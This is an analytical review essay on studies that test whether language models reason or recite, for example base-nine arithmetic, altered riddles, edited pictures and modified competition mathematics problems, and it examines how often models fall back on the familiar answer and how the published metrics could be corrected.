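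The room task compares two changes that are even more closely matched. Swapping north with south and swapping east with west are both reflections, but the north–south swap is common in software because some programs draw with the vertical axis pointing up and others with it pointing down. With written reasoning, GPT-4 placed all the objects correctly in 71% of rooms after the north–south swap and in 23% after the east–west swap. GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 also did better after the north–south swap, but Claude did worse.

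The same thing happened on a smaller scale with guitar chords. With standard tuning, GPT-4 gave correct finger positions for 47.5% of chords when it answered directly. When the researchers lowered the bottom string by a tone, as many guitarists do, accuracy fell to 22.5%. When they instead raised that string by a semitone, a smaller but rarer change, accuracy fell to 11.7%.

So familiarity with the particular condition did help these models, but almost any of the rival explanations would lead us to expect that.

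### What the accuracies leave out

GPT-4 got 766 of the 1,000 base-nine sums wrong when it answered directly. Wu and colleagues report this as an accuracy of 23.4%, but they don't report how many of the wrong answers were the base-ten sum, which could be anywhere from none to all 766. If nearly all of them were, GPT-4 was adding in base ten, whereas if they were scattered around the right answer, it was adding in base nine and doing it badly. Accuracy, the study's main measure, therefore can't settle the question in its title, *Reasoning or Reciting?* The omission is surprising, since the filter guarantees that every base-nine item has a different answer in base ten. The researchers published the models' full responses, so anyone can make the count, and later studies report such counts for other models and tasks.

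They come closest to studying the errors in a logic task, which asks whether a conclusion follows from given premises. They looked at what predicts a correct answer across 1,204 problems, and found that all the models did better when the correct verdict on the argument agreed with the model's prior belief about the conclusion. This suggests models sometimes judged whether the conclusion was true and ignored the premises, which is a form of intrusion.

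For some of the other tasks, the design lets us recover part of what the accuracies hide. What helps is to know how a model would score if it ignored the change completely, and how it would score by guessing. In the card game SET, for instance, the model sees twelve cards, is told two that belong together and must pick the third. The researchers inverted one of the rules for what belongs together. These are GPT-4's scores when it answered directly:

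| Task | Familiar version | Changed version | Ignoring the change | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-nine sums | 100.0% | 23.4% | 0% | about 0% |
| Output of ThonPy programs | 58.4% | 18.6% | 0% | about 0% |
| SET with one rule inverted | 100.0% | 21.0% | 0% | 10% |
| Directions rotated by 180 degrees | 79.0% | 6.0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Chess with bishops and knights swapped | 73.8% | 50.0% | 0% | 50% |

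Ignorance alone does not produce a score below the guessing level. In the directions task, each of 100 rooms held three objects, and an answer counted only if all three were in the right place. Wu and colleagues estimate that 4 of the 24 ways of placing three objects in four directions would count as correct, which gives the guessing level of 16.7%. GPT-4 scored 6% when answering directly and 9% when it wrote out its reasoning. Random guessing would score 6% or lower on only about one in 800 runs of the test. Something led GPT-4 away from the right answers, most likely its use of the usual directions, which put every object on the wrong side.

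Using the usual directions throughout can't explain all of GPT-4's failures. A model that did this would place no objects correctly, but in the study, GPT-4's direct answers placed 34% of individual objects correctly, or 102 of 300. The six correct rooms account for 18 of these, which leaves 84 in rooms that GPT-4 got wrong. A failed room can have at most two correct objects, so at least 42 of the 94 failed rooms mixed right and wrong placements. Partial intrusion would produce this pattern. For example, a model that swapped north and south but left east and west as usual would place half of the objects correctly and would still fail every room, because the three objects always involve both axes.

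The strongest model did worst on the rotated rooms, while PaLM-2 got 93% of them right, slightly more than with the usual directions. Wu and colleagues suggest that differences in the models' training text may explain this. They also cite earlier work in which larger models relied more on their training text when a task contradicted it.

The chess task is less revealing than it first appears. The model must judge whether a short opening is legal. An opening in which each side moves a pawn and then brings out a bishop may be legal in ordinary chess but illegal when the bishops start on the knights' squares. Of the 400 openings, 200 were legal only in the ordinary game and 200 only in the changed one, so a model that assumed the ordinary set-up would be wrong every time. GPT-4 scored 50.0% when answering directly and 53.6% with written reasoning, and it named the pieces' new starting squares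 perfectly in the comprehension check.

This rules out a model that always uses the familiar set-up, but not much else. Let r be the share of openings that GPT-4 judged by the changed set-up, d the share it judged by the ordinary one and g the share it guessed, and assume that it made no other mistakes. Then

r + d + g = 1

accuracy = r + g/2

At an accuracy of 50%, these give r = d. GPT-4 may have used each set-up half of the time, or it may have guessed throughout, with r and d both at zero. Answering "yes" to everything would also give exactly 50%. The intrusion share can't distinguish these possibilities. The only wrong answer to each yes-or-no question here is the familiar one, so the share is 100% for any model that makes a mistake.

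In the drawing task, we can see the familiar answer directly. GPT-4 had to write code that draws an object upside down, along with a line that starts at the top of the picture and should end up at the bottom. In some examples it moved the line correctly but drew the house upright. Human judges also sorted the objects by whether they have a usual way up. When GPT-4 had to turn the objects over, its success rate fell from 89.5% to 44.9% for objects with a usual way up, but only from 72.1% to 68.6% for the others, where an unturned drawing is just as acceptable. Upside-down houses may also be harder to draw, so the percentages alone don't prove intrusion, but an upright house next to a correctly moved line is hard to explain another way.

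On a coding task, GPT-4 wrote correct programs for 87.4% of 164 problems in Python and 68.2% in ThonPy. On the 53 problems where an ordinary Python solution fails in ThonPy, its accuracy fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. The full set understated the drop by about half because it included problems that a model could solve without applying the new rule.

### Five objections

Wu and colleagues discuss most of the objections to their study themselves, including the objection that the tasks may be unequally difficult. They mention the longer sums in base nine and the extra digit in base eleven, and they admit that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Their own data support a better reply than the one they give. GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit sums in base ten right but only 38.6% of two-digit sums in base nine, even though the four-digit sums have twice as many columns and more chances to carry.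 Length and carrying therefore can't account for the gap. The remaining difficulty is using an unfamiliar digit table, which is hard to separate from the lack of practice that they set out to detect.

A second objection is that GPT-4 did not pass every comprehension check perfectly. The researchers grant that this leaves some uncertainty but answer that the gaps in accuracy are too large for it to matter much. The arithmetic above supports that answer for GPT-4 in base nine, but not for Claude or PaLM-2. The researchers add that passing the check in base ten and failing it in base nine is itself a sign of dependence on the familiar case. That is reasonable, but failing the check is a different failure from being unable to add.

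People also slow down and make mistakes in base nine. As we have seen, the reply is that people have the competence and need only time. The study includes no human scores to support this, and Wu and colleagues accept that their set-up may not have given the models enough room to work either. They regard the worked examples as extra room, and the gap remained when these were added. In the slides for a talk on the study, they also ask why human performance should be the yardstick. They seem right to question it when the aim is to find out what procedure a model has. A person who answers 89 out of habit has also made an intrusion error, and we would want to explain it in the same way.

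One objection is that the result is trivial, since a model will obviously do better on what it has seen more often. Wu and colleagues agree that it resembles the familiar gap between training and test performance. They answer that an ideal learner would have formed a general concept of addition and applied it anywhere, as physicists apply their mathematics to imaginary universes. People who raise the objection accept the finding and dispute only whether it is surprising. But few people would have guessed in advance that GPT-4's accuracy would fall by 18 points in base eight and 77 in base nine.

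The last objection is that a better prompt might close the gap. Wu and colleagues think this is unlikely but say it can't be ruled out. Zhu and colleagues tested it within months. In their method, the model solves practice sums and writes down each step as a rule, such as 5+A = F in base 16. The researchers keep the rules that appear often enough in correct solutions, and the model then looks them up while solving new sums. GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from 83.3% with ordinary worked examples to 100% with this method in base 16, from 52.8% to 88.9% in base 11, and from 75.0% to 86.1% in base 9. The test was small. The base-nine percentages correspond to 27 and 31 correct answers out of 36.

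So the gap closed in base 16, at least on this handful of sums, and narrowed elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues read through GPT-4's mistakes in base 16 and found that 81% came from wrong rules, meaning that GPT-4 mostly knew how to work through the columns but got the single-digit sums wrong. The rules that corrected these mistakes came from GPT-4's own attempts. It sometimes produced the right single-digit sums, and the researchers' filter picked them out. When the researchers replaced the results in the rules with random ones, average accuracy across bases and lengths fell from 78.4% to 23.7%, so the gain did not come from the format of the prompt.

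GPT-3.5, by contrast, improved little even with GPT-4's rules in its prompt. Zhu and colleagues attributed this to a strong tendency to fall back on its own "mostly decimal rules". This is an observation about the model's reasoning rather than a count, but it describes decimal rules intruding in individual steps even when the prompt contains the correct rule.

Later work makes it even harder to treat one score from one prompt as a measure of what a model can do. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, changing the first word of the reasoning was enough to produce the large gains. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives newer models 32 attempts at each problem in bases 7 and 10 and records how many problems remain unsolved.

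### Puzzles in which the base hardly matters

*Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict these findings. It used puzzles from linguistics competitions, in which the solver has to work out how an unknown language builds its numbers. Languages differ in their base (Yoruba uses twenty, for example) and in how they combine the parts of a number. The researchers found that models did badly on these puzzles mainly because the operations were unstated. "Twenty-three" means twenty plus three, but no part of the word means "plus". When the researchers wrote in the plus and times signs, o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, solved essentially all the puzzles.

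To test whether unusual bases also caused errors, Bhattacharya and colleagues made simple puzzles that differed only in the base, from 4 to 19, with two versions for each base. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all 30 puzzles outside base ten, while GPT-4 missed two and GPT-3.5 missed 16. The researchers conclude that an unusual base does not by itself hinder a sufficiently advanced model.

These puzzles ask for something quite different from adding in the base, however. They give the values in ordinary decimal, and only the unknown symbols follow the other base. The study's template for a related puzzle, about the order of digits, gives the values of AB, AC and DB and asks for DC. A puzzle of the same form in base nine could give AB = 51, AC = 47 and DB = 42. One way to solve it is to work out that A is 5, B is 6, C is 2 and D is 4, so that DC is 4×9 + 2 = 38. But going from AB to AC changes only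 the last symbol, and so does going from DB to DC. Hence

DC = DB + AC − AB = 42 + 47 − 51 = 38

in any base whatever. A solver can get the right answer in base-ten arithmetic without ever finding out what the base is.

Such puzzles also have no familiar answer that a model could give by mistake. Reading AB = 51 and AC = 47 as ordinary decimals would make A both 5 and 4, which is impossible. But adding 27+62 in base ten gives 89, and the only sign of the error is the 9, a digit that base nine doesn't have. GPT-3.5's results also suggest that the two tests measure different things. It solved both puzzles in base 9 and both in base 11 but neither in base 8, whereas it did better on the sums in base 8 than in the other two.

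GPT-4, which was tested in both studies, solved both base-nine puzzles but got more than three quarters of the base-nine sums wrong. The puzzle results count against a broad reading of the 2023 result, that models of that generation failed whenever a problem involved an unusual base. They are consistent with a narrower reading, that GPT-4 had a well-practised way of adding in base ten and a much less reliable way of adding in base nine. Because the two newer models made no mistakes on the puzzles, even the narrower reading should be applied only to the models Wu and colleagues tested until someone repeats the sums with newer ones.

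## Experiments that count how often the wrong answer is the familiar one

Later studies of altered arithmetic, redefined words and edited pictures do record how often a model gives the familiar answer. But they define this rate differently, and several of their main percentages are shares of all answers rather than of wrong answers.

### Nine changed rules of arithmetic

MatheMagic takes short calculations from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and changes one rule of arithmetic. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a popular source because models have probably memorized many of the ordinary results. Their nine kinds of change would have these effects on 15+4, which is normally 19:

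| Change | Right answer to 15+4 |
|---|---|
| Plus means times | 60 |
| Swap the digits 2 and 8 in the question and the result | 19 |
| Reverse the digits of each number and of the result | 55 |
| Move the last digit of each number and of the result to the front | 55 |
| Replace the first number with cos 60°, which is 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Add 5 to the result | 24 |
| Make the result negative | −19 |
| Keep only the remainder after dividing the result by 7 | 5 |
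| Write the result in base eight | 23 |

The last four changes apply only to the finished result, so a model has to work out the ordinary answer first. If it answers 19, it may have stopped a step early. This is still an intrusion error, but it is weaker evidence of a stored routine than answering 89 to a base-nine problem, which can be solved without finding the base-ten sum. The prompt also included the instruction to answer "using decimal numbers only". This was probably meant to make the answers easy to score, but 19 arguably follows that instruction even when the rule requires base eight.

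The ordinary answer is correct for about 20% of the problems because some changes don't affect the result. Swapping 2 and 8 doesn't change the answer to 15+4, and reversing digits doesn't change the answer to 12+34, because 21+43 is 64, which reverses to 46. Even O'Brien and colleagues' printed example of swapped digits has the ordinary answer. Swapping 1 and 2 turns 123+10 into 213+20, which is 233, and swapping back gives 133.

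To measure intrusion, O'Brien and colleagues count how many of a model's answers are right by ordinary arithmetic. They draw a dashed line at 20%, the share of problems where the ordinary answer is also correct under the new rule. A model that followed the new rule perfectly would therefore score 20%, and one that ignored it would score 100%. The line does not mark the result of guessing. Suppose a model scores 40% and gets all the coinciding problems right. Those problems account for 20 points, and the other 20 come from the remaining 80% of the problems, so the model gave the ordinary answer on a quarter of the problems where that answer was wrong.

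The test has two versions. In one, the prompt states the rule. In the other, the model sees only solved examples, from none to 512, and has to work out the rule itself. These are some of the accuracies, where the number in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of adjustable values:

| Model | No examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples | Rule stated, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
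| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 40.3% | 44.3% | 47.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8% | 40.8% | 46.8% | 51.1% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19.7% | 42.3% | 51.2% | 57.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0% | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.7% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 16.9% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.9% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% |

The curves for ordinary answers come from the version without a stated rule. Larger models such as Qwen2.5 32B give fewer ordinary answers as the number of examples grows, but their curves stay above the dashed line. The curves for smaller models stay much higher, and Qwen2.5 7B's falls and then rises again as the prompt gets longer. The researchers also sorted the errors of Qwen2.5 72B. On most rules, more examples led to fewer ordinary answers but more wrong answers of other kinds, which suggests that the model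 had stopped ignoring the rule and was applying it badly. With swapped or reversed digits, ordinary answers remained common even after 512 examples.

In the last column of the table, one sentence stating the rule helped Qwen2.5 7B more than 512 examples did, and it raised the 1.5B model from roughly the score plain arithmetic would get to 43.1%. Many of the ordinary answers must therefore have come from models that could apply the rule but had not worked out what it was, and ordinary arithmetic is a reasonable fallback in that position. This makes it hard to fully accept O'Brien and colleagues' conclusion that reliance on memorized arithmetic is a key barrier to reasoning on these tasks. The base-nine tests state the rule, so these curves probably overstate how often the same models would give the ordinary answer there.

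Another problem with the measure is that it depends on how many answers the scoring program can read. Without examples, only 36.0% of the smallest model's answers were in a form the program could read. With 32 examples, 77.6% were, and the model's rate of ordinary answers was at its highest. Because the readable share had more than doubled, the rate of ordinary answers could have doubled without any change in how the model calculated. Counting ordinary answers as a share of readable answers would remove this effect.

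Extra training on ordinary mathematics seems to have lowered scores. With 64 examples, a version of Qwen2.5 7B that its developers had trained further on mathematics scored 20.4%, while the general version scored 34.7%. We would expect about this lower score from a model that nearly always gave the ordinary answer, but the specialized training may also have weakened the model's ability to learn from examples of any sort.

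O'Brien and colleagues then trained the general 7B model on the changed rules (fine-tuning), with 2,500 prompts for each rule and eight solved examples in each prompt. Accuracy on the training problems rose by up to 60.6 points. On new problems, it rose by 55.1 points for negation but fell by 21.4 points for swapped digits and 14.3 for rotated digits. Training on a single rule made the model worse at all the others. When the researchers trained it on eight rules and tested it on the ninth, accuracy improved clearly only for negation, which rose by 31.3 points.

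These results are weak evidence that the model learns a separate routine for each rule, because the nine rules have little in common, and practice in adding a constant wouldn't help anyone reverse digits. Training in base seven and testing in base nine would be a fairer trial, because only the base changes. The results also include changes in accuracy but not the kinds of error, so accuracy on swapped digits could have fallen because the model did ordinary arithmetic more often or because it used another rule from its training.

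### Choosing between two answers

Developers often have one language model judge the output of another. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models do this, and one of the harder trials used base-nine sums from Wu and colleagues. The judge saw a sum and two worked solutions. For 75+48, one solution correctly reached 134. The other added in base ten and reached 123, but labelled its steps as base nine, as in "In base-9, 5+8=13". A judge could tell them apart just by checking the single-digit sums.

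GPT-4 picked the correct solution between 20% and 22% of the time under four different prompts, when tossing a coin would give 50%. Zeng and colleagues showed each pair twice, with the order reversed, and recorded how often the judge picked the same solution both times. The percentages fit 54 problems, or 108 judgments. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 was right in 23 judgments and picked the same solution twice for 39 problems. The other 15 problems contributed one right judgment each. If a is the number of problems it got right both times, then

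2a + 15 = 23

so a = 4. GPT-4 consistently chose the correct solution for 4 problems and the mislabelled base-ten solution for 35.

The advantage of a forced choice over counting 89s is that a slip cannot produce a third answer, so a score well below 50% is direct evidence that the familiar solution attracted the judge. The disadvantage, as with the chess openings, is that the intrusion share is always 100%, so only the distance below 50% is informative. Several other models scored 50% or close to it and almost never picked the same solution twice, because they were choosing by position.

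The 20% is lower than it would have been for base-nine sums in general, because Zeng and colleagues selected sums that GPT-4 had solved with 16 worked examples but got wrong with four or fewer. GPT-4 was also mediocre at judging the same sums in base ten, where it scored 63.9% with the plainest prompt, but 24 of its 33 consistent choices there were correct.

Under a fifth prompt, GPT-4 wrote a list of criteria and its own solution before judging, and its score in base nine rose to 93.5%. A model with only a base-ten routine would be very unlikely to score that high. GPT-4's preference for the familiar solution was strong, but it depended on how the prompt set up the task. This fits the view that the model has a general procedure that uses base ten by default better than the view that it has no general procedure.

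Tests that redefine words also make the model choose between two answers. In the Redefine task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the prompt gives a common word or symbol a new meaning, and one answer uses the new meaning while the other uses the old. Larger models did worse, and in more than half of the model families the largest model scored no better than guessing. In *Pitfalls of Scale* (2025), Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues found a similar trend when they redefined physical constants and units.

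The newest models have largely overcome this problem for redefined words. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, ran 1,244 of the Redefine items and found that GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%. When they removed the redefinitions, the two GPT models chose the usual meaning about 98% of the time, which confirms that the wrong option was the default and that the redefinition changed nearly every answer. Other kinds of redefinition may still cause errors. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) reports that three leading models sometimes went back to the usual meaning of logic operators that the prompt had redefined, but it tested only 30 tasks.

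### Familiar counts in altered pictures

The picture tests produce some of the highest intrusion figures. Vo and colleagues, who made the five-legged puma, tested five models from 2025 on 464 pictures, each at three sizes. The pictures cover seven subjects: animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions, and grids of dots or tally marks. All five models correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures. On the main test, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar answer.

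The 75.70% is a share of all answers. Dividing it by the 82.95% that were wrong doesn't give a valid intrusion share (the result would be 91%), because the accuracy figure includes original optical illusions as well as altered ones, and the familiar answer is right on the originals.

Vo and colleagues give both rates only for the grids. In a grid, the number of marks follows a regular pattern from the edge to the centre, except in one cell. The models gave the number that the pattern predicts in 43.45% of all answers, or 56.02% of the wrong ones. Miscounting could account for much of the second figure, because the odd cell differs from the pattern by a single mark. A model that miscounts by one, and is equally likely to go up or down, would give the pattern's number half of the time. The grids were also new, so whatever drew the models to that number came from the picture and not from a fact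 learned in training.

Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the animal has four legs. Averaged over all seven subjects, the models were right on 100% of the originals and 25.11% of the altered pictures. They said yes to every original but to only about 75% of the altered pictures, so they detected some of the changes, and the researchers' conclusion that models can't tell the two apart is too strong. A general tendency to say yes would also raise the score on the originals and lower the score on the altered pictures.

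Removing the background, so that less of the picture pointed to the familiar subject, raised accuracy by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and cut familiar answers by 40.58 points, to 35.12%. Only about half of the lost familiar answers seem to have become correct, while the rest became other mistakes. Long reasoning had a similar effect in some models, where familiar answers kept getting rarer after accuracy had begun to fall. A high rate of familiar answers hides the fact that some of them must have come from models that could not have counted correctly anyway.

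Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the component that processes images, and it got leg counts right 95.26% of the time. The output therefore contained the information needed to count the legs, but that information had too little influence on the models' answers. Worked examples of altered pictures did not help, and telling the models to rely only on the image helped very little.

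*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test, with 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of one part, such as a giraffe with one head and the same giraffe with five. Most of the numbers are small, so counting should be easy. For each picture, 25 screened people had at most 25 seconds each to look, and their majority answer was right on 98.9% of the originals and 97.5% of the altered pictures. A single person would probably do a little worse. With their reasoning modes switched off, 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the originals and 49.5% on the altered pictures.

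On the altered pictures, 39.1% of the models' answers gave the usual number and 11.4% gave some other wrong number, so the intrusion share is 39.1/50.5, or 77%. Alzahrani and colleagues do not correct this for chance. Each question had four options, and the usual number was always one of the three wrong ones, so a model that erred at random would pick it a third of the time. The correction for accidental matches, (I − q)/(1 − q), then gives

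(0.77 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.66

When the two numbers are next to each other, as with one tail and two tails, slips would produce the usual number more often than that. If half of the slips did so, the corrected share would be about 55%.

But the researchers also asked the questions without options, and the models gave the usual number 39.3% of the time and the right answer 46.8% of the time. The usual number therefore made up 74% of the wrong answers, almost the same raw share as with options, so the list of options did not create the effect.

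The models gave the usual number more often when the edit removed parts (64% to 67% of the time) than when it added them (22% to 36%, depending on the size of the change), which also counts against ordinary miscounting. Overlooking a fifth leg is a simple mistake, but a model that reports four legs when three are visible has included a leg that is not in the picture. It might have treated the missing leg as hidden, but that would also mean relying on what such animals usually look like.

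Alzahrani and colleagues tried several remedies. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points and reduced the usual answers by 4.8. Warning the models that some pictures were altered had effects of the same size. Changing "parrot" to "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models gave the usual number because they recognized the subject in the picture, not because they read its name. The researchers also made 14 open models give more weight to the relevant part of the image. This raised accuracy by 3.3 points, though they chose the best of 12 settings for each model, which inflates the result.

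In these trials, when a model stopped giving the familiar answer, it nearly always gave the correct one instead, unlike in the background test of Vo and colleagues. A likely reason is that the numbers are small, so a model that stops relying on the usual count can get the right one.

### Comparing the rates

| Test | Familiar answers as a share of | Allowance for chance |
|---|---|---|
| MatheMagic | All answers, including unreadable ones | None for slips; the 20% line marks problems where both rules agree |
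| Base-nine judging | All choices | Guessing gives 50%; each pair appears in both orders |
| Redefined words | All choices | Guessing gives 50%; a control removes the new meaning |
| Pictures by Vo and colleagues | All answers, and for grids also wrong answers | None |
| CounterCount | All answers and wrong answers | None; one of the three wrong options is familiar |

None of these studies estimates how often an ordinary slip would produce the familiar answer. The forced-choice tests avoid the problem by allowing no other wrong answers, and CounterCount reports enough data for a rough correction. In MatheMagic, the error breakdown for Qwen2.5 72B comes closest to an intrusion share because it separates familiar answers from other mistakes and from unreadable output.

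Averaging the arithmetic and picture results into one rate would be wrong, even with a common formula. The picture tests pit a stored fact, rather than a stored routine, against what the image shows, and a model with an excellent general method of counting could fail them by not using it. Their high intrusion rates are therefore good evidence that familiar knowledge can override information the model already has, but not that models add by a routine tied to base ten. The judging test bears most directly on that question, and changing its prompt was enough to reverse GPT-4's preference.

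## Altered riddles and mathematics problems, tested on models and people

Every model has presumably memorized the fact that pumas have four legs, so the picture tests could not compare well-memorized facts with barely memorized ones. Riddles allow this comparison because a model can reproduce some word for word and others hardly at all. If the familiar answer to a changed question comes from memorization, it should appear more often when the model has memorized the original better.

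### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues, who altered the cowboy riddle, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. "What do you call a fly without wings?" (a walk) became "What do you call a fly with wings?" (a fly). In another riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and get one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, and the plain answer is four people.

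Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, giving one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. The researchers report that none of the models used extended reasoning. They also tested 100 adults at Princeton University, who each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper with no time limit.

The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% of them right compared with 50.5% of the originals.

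The human scores show that the changed task was easier than the original, at least for people. This addresses an objection to most accuracy comparisons, that the changed task may simply be harder. The changed task also requires very little reasoning. A model that can solve the original fish riddle can surely count two fathers and two sons as four people.

Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick. The scoring recorded the kind of reasoning a model used, not whether its answer matched the original riddle's, so this figure is not an intrusion share. It would include wrong answers based on a newly invented trick, and it might exclude some that repeated the original answer, because the researchers classed a few original answers as literal (the animal that looks and acts like a cat but is not a cat is a kitten).

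The main scoring also accepted some familiar answers as correct. In the version the models received, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. A model could answer that the horse's name was Sunday and still be marked correct, because the story remains consistent. Models looked for a trick in 49.7% of their answers to altered riddles, and judging by the error figures, about a tenth of those answers counted as correct. The gap between original and altered riddles was larger under a stricter scoring that accepted only the intended answer.

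Fascendini and colleagues compare the 90.8% with a figure of 57.6% for people, but the human figure is the share of errors on the *original* riddles that came from taking the question literally. On the altered riddles, people looked for a trick in 11.6% of their answers. They got 19.5% of these riddles wrong, so looking for a trick can explain at most about 60% of their errors.

The models knew many of the riddles and most of the people didn't, so the results don't show that people resist memorized answers better than models do. The researchers discarded answers from people who already knew the riddle, and the low human score on the originals suggests that most of the others had no solution to recall. A fairer comparison would give the altered riddles, without warning, to people who know the originals well.

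### Memory of the original riddle

To measure how well the models had memorized the original riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of every riddle and asked it to continue the text exactly. They chose 40% after a pilot, because a shorter opening often does not identify the riddle and a longer one leaves little to recall except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?" They scored how closely each continuation matched the real text, from 0 to 1, and counted a score of at least 0.8 as nearly word for word.

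| Model | Riddles continued nearly word for word | Originals right | Altered versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
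| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Models that recited more riddles from memory did better on the originals. With Gemini 3.1 Pro excluded, they did worse on the altered versions. The three models that recited 10% of the riddles or fewer scored between 50% and 57% on the altered versions, and the other five scored between 35% and 47%.

The researchers also found that when a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving the original (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.43 times as high, and its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. Starting from the average scores, these ratios would raise accuracy on an original from 84.9% to about 89% and lower accuracy on an altered version from 50.7% to about 44%.

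Knowing a riddle well helps a model with the original and hurts it on the altered version, as we would expect if the model reuses something it has stored about the original. These opposite effects are better evidence of memory than an accuracy gap is, since a harder or less practised task can also produce a gap. If some riddles were just easier than others, or some models just more capable, better recall would probably go with better scores on both versions. The opposite effects also remained after the analysis adjusted for differences between models and between riddles, though such adjustments are never perfect.

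The result does not show what that something is. The test measures whether the model remembers the question's wording, so we have to infer that it also remembers the answer. The result is also a correlation, since nobody made a model forget a riddle and then checked whether it could solve the altered version.

Memory of particular riddles can't fully explain the errors either. Llama 3.3's continuations resembled the real riddles least, yet it got half of the altered versions wrong. A general habit of looking for tricks would explain this better than a stored answer. A model can also memorize riddles without applying the stored answers to altered versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but got 86.0% of the altered versions right, compared with 34.6% for Opus. Gemini looked for tricks in only a small fraction of the altered riddles.

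One possible reason is that Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned before answering without showing it. The researchers explicitly switched reasoning off only for Qwen3.5 and otherwise kept the default settings. But they report that no model used a reasoning mode, so this is speculation.

### Competition problems that need a new method

Mathematics problems test the same idea but can take real work to solve. Huang and colleagues, who changed the problem about presenters at a round table, started from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a well-known collection from American school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote two variations of each problem, both with a different answer from the original. The simple edit changes details such as the numbers and leaves the original method usable, while the hard edit, like the one made to the round-table problem, rules that method out.

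The study tested 18 models from 2024 and earlier, without access to a calculator or a program. These are five of them:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Errors on hard edits that gave the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 10 of 61 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 14 of 169 |
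| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 13 of 171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 18 of 251 |

The simple edits show that most of these models had not merely memorized answers, but MetaMath 13B, a small model specialized in mathematics, seems to have done so. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from the half of MATH that developers use for training and 5.2% of those from the half reserved for testing. After simple edits, it solved 7.3% and 7.8% respectively, so its advantage on the training half disappeared.

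The drop on hard edits is more difficult to interpret because these problems were designed to require more advanced mathematics as well as a different method. Even a model with no tendency to reuse the old method would lose accuracy on them. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 errors from each of two models, concentrating on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 8 of o1-mini's errors (40%) and 5 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorization of the original problem or its method. With so few errors sampled, the true share for o1-mini could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

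Intrusion errors were much rarer. They made up 3% to 16% of each model's errors on hard edits, across 18 models. With all the models' errors combined, their share was 6.5% on hard edits and 4.5% on simple edits.

The two measures differ because an old method can lead to a new wrong answer. In base-nine addition the old routine always gives the default answer, but a hard edit may change the numbers as well. One original problem asks for all integers n that satisfy

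⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2

where the brackets mean rounding down, and the answer is 5. The edited problem asks for the smallest integer that satisfies

⌊n²/9⌋ − ⌊n/3⌋² = 2

The altered problem asks for the smallest value, which is 10. In one attempt, o1-mini correctly found that 10 and 13 both work, but gave both as its answer. Huang and colleagues think it was still answering the original request for all values. Counting answers that match the original answer, 5, would miss this error. The model may also have simply misread "smallest", and a single answer isn't enough to tell which happened.

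The original answer makes up 15% of o1-mini's errors and 7% of Llama 3.1 8B's, but o1-mini gave it on only 9 problems, compared with Llama's 18. Its share is larger for o1-mini because that model made far fewer other errors. These counts support Huang and colleagues' expectation that other mistakes become rarer as models improve, but not their expectation that memorization will matter more.

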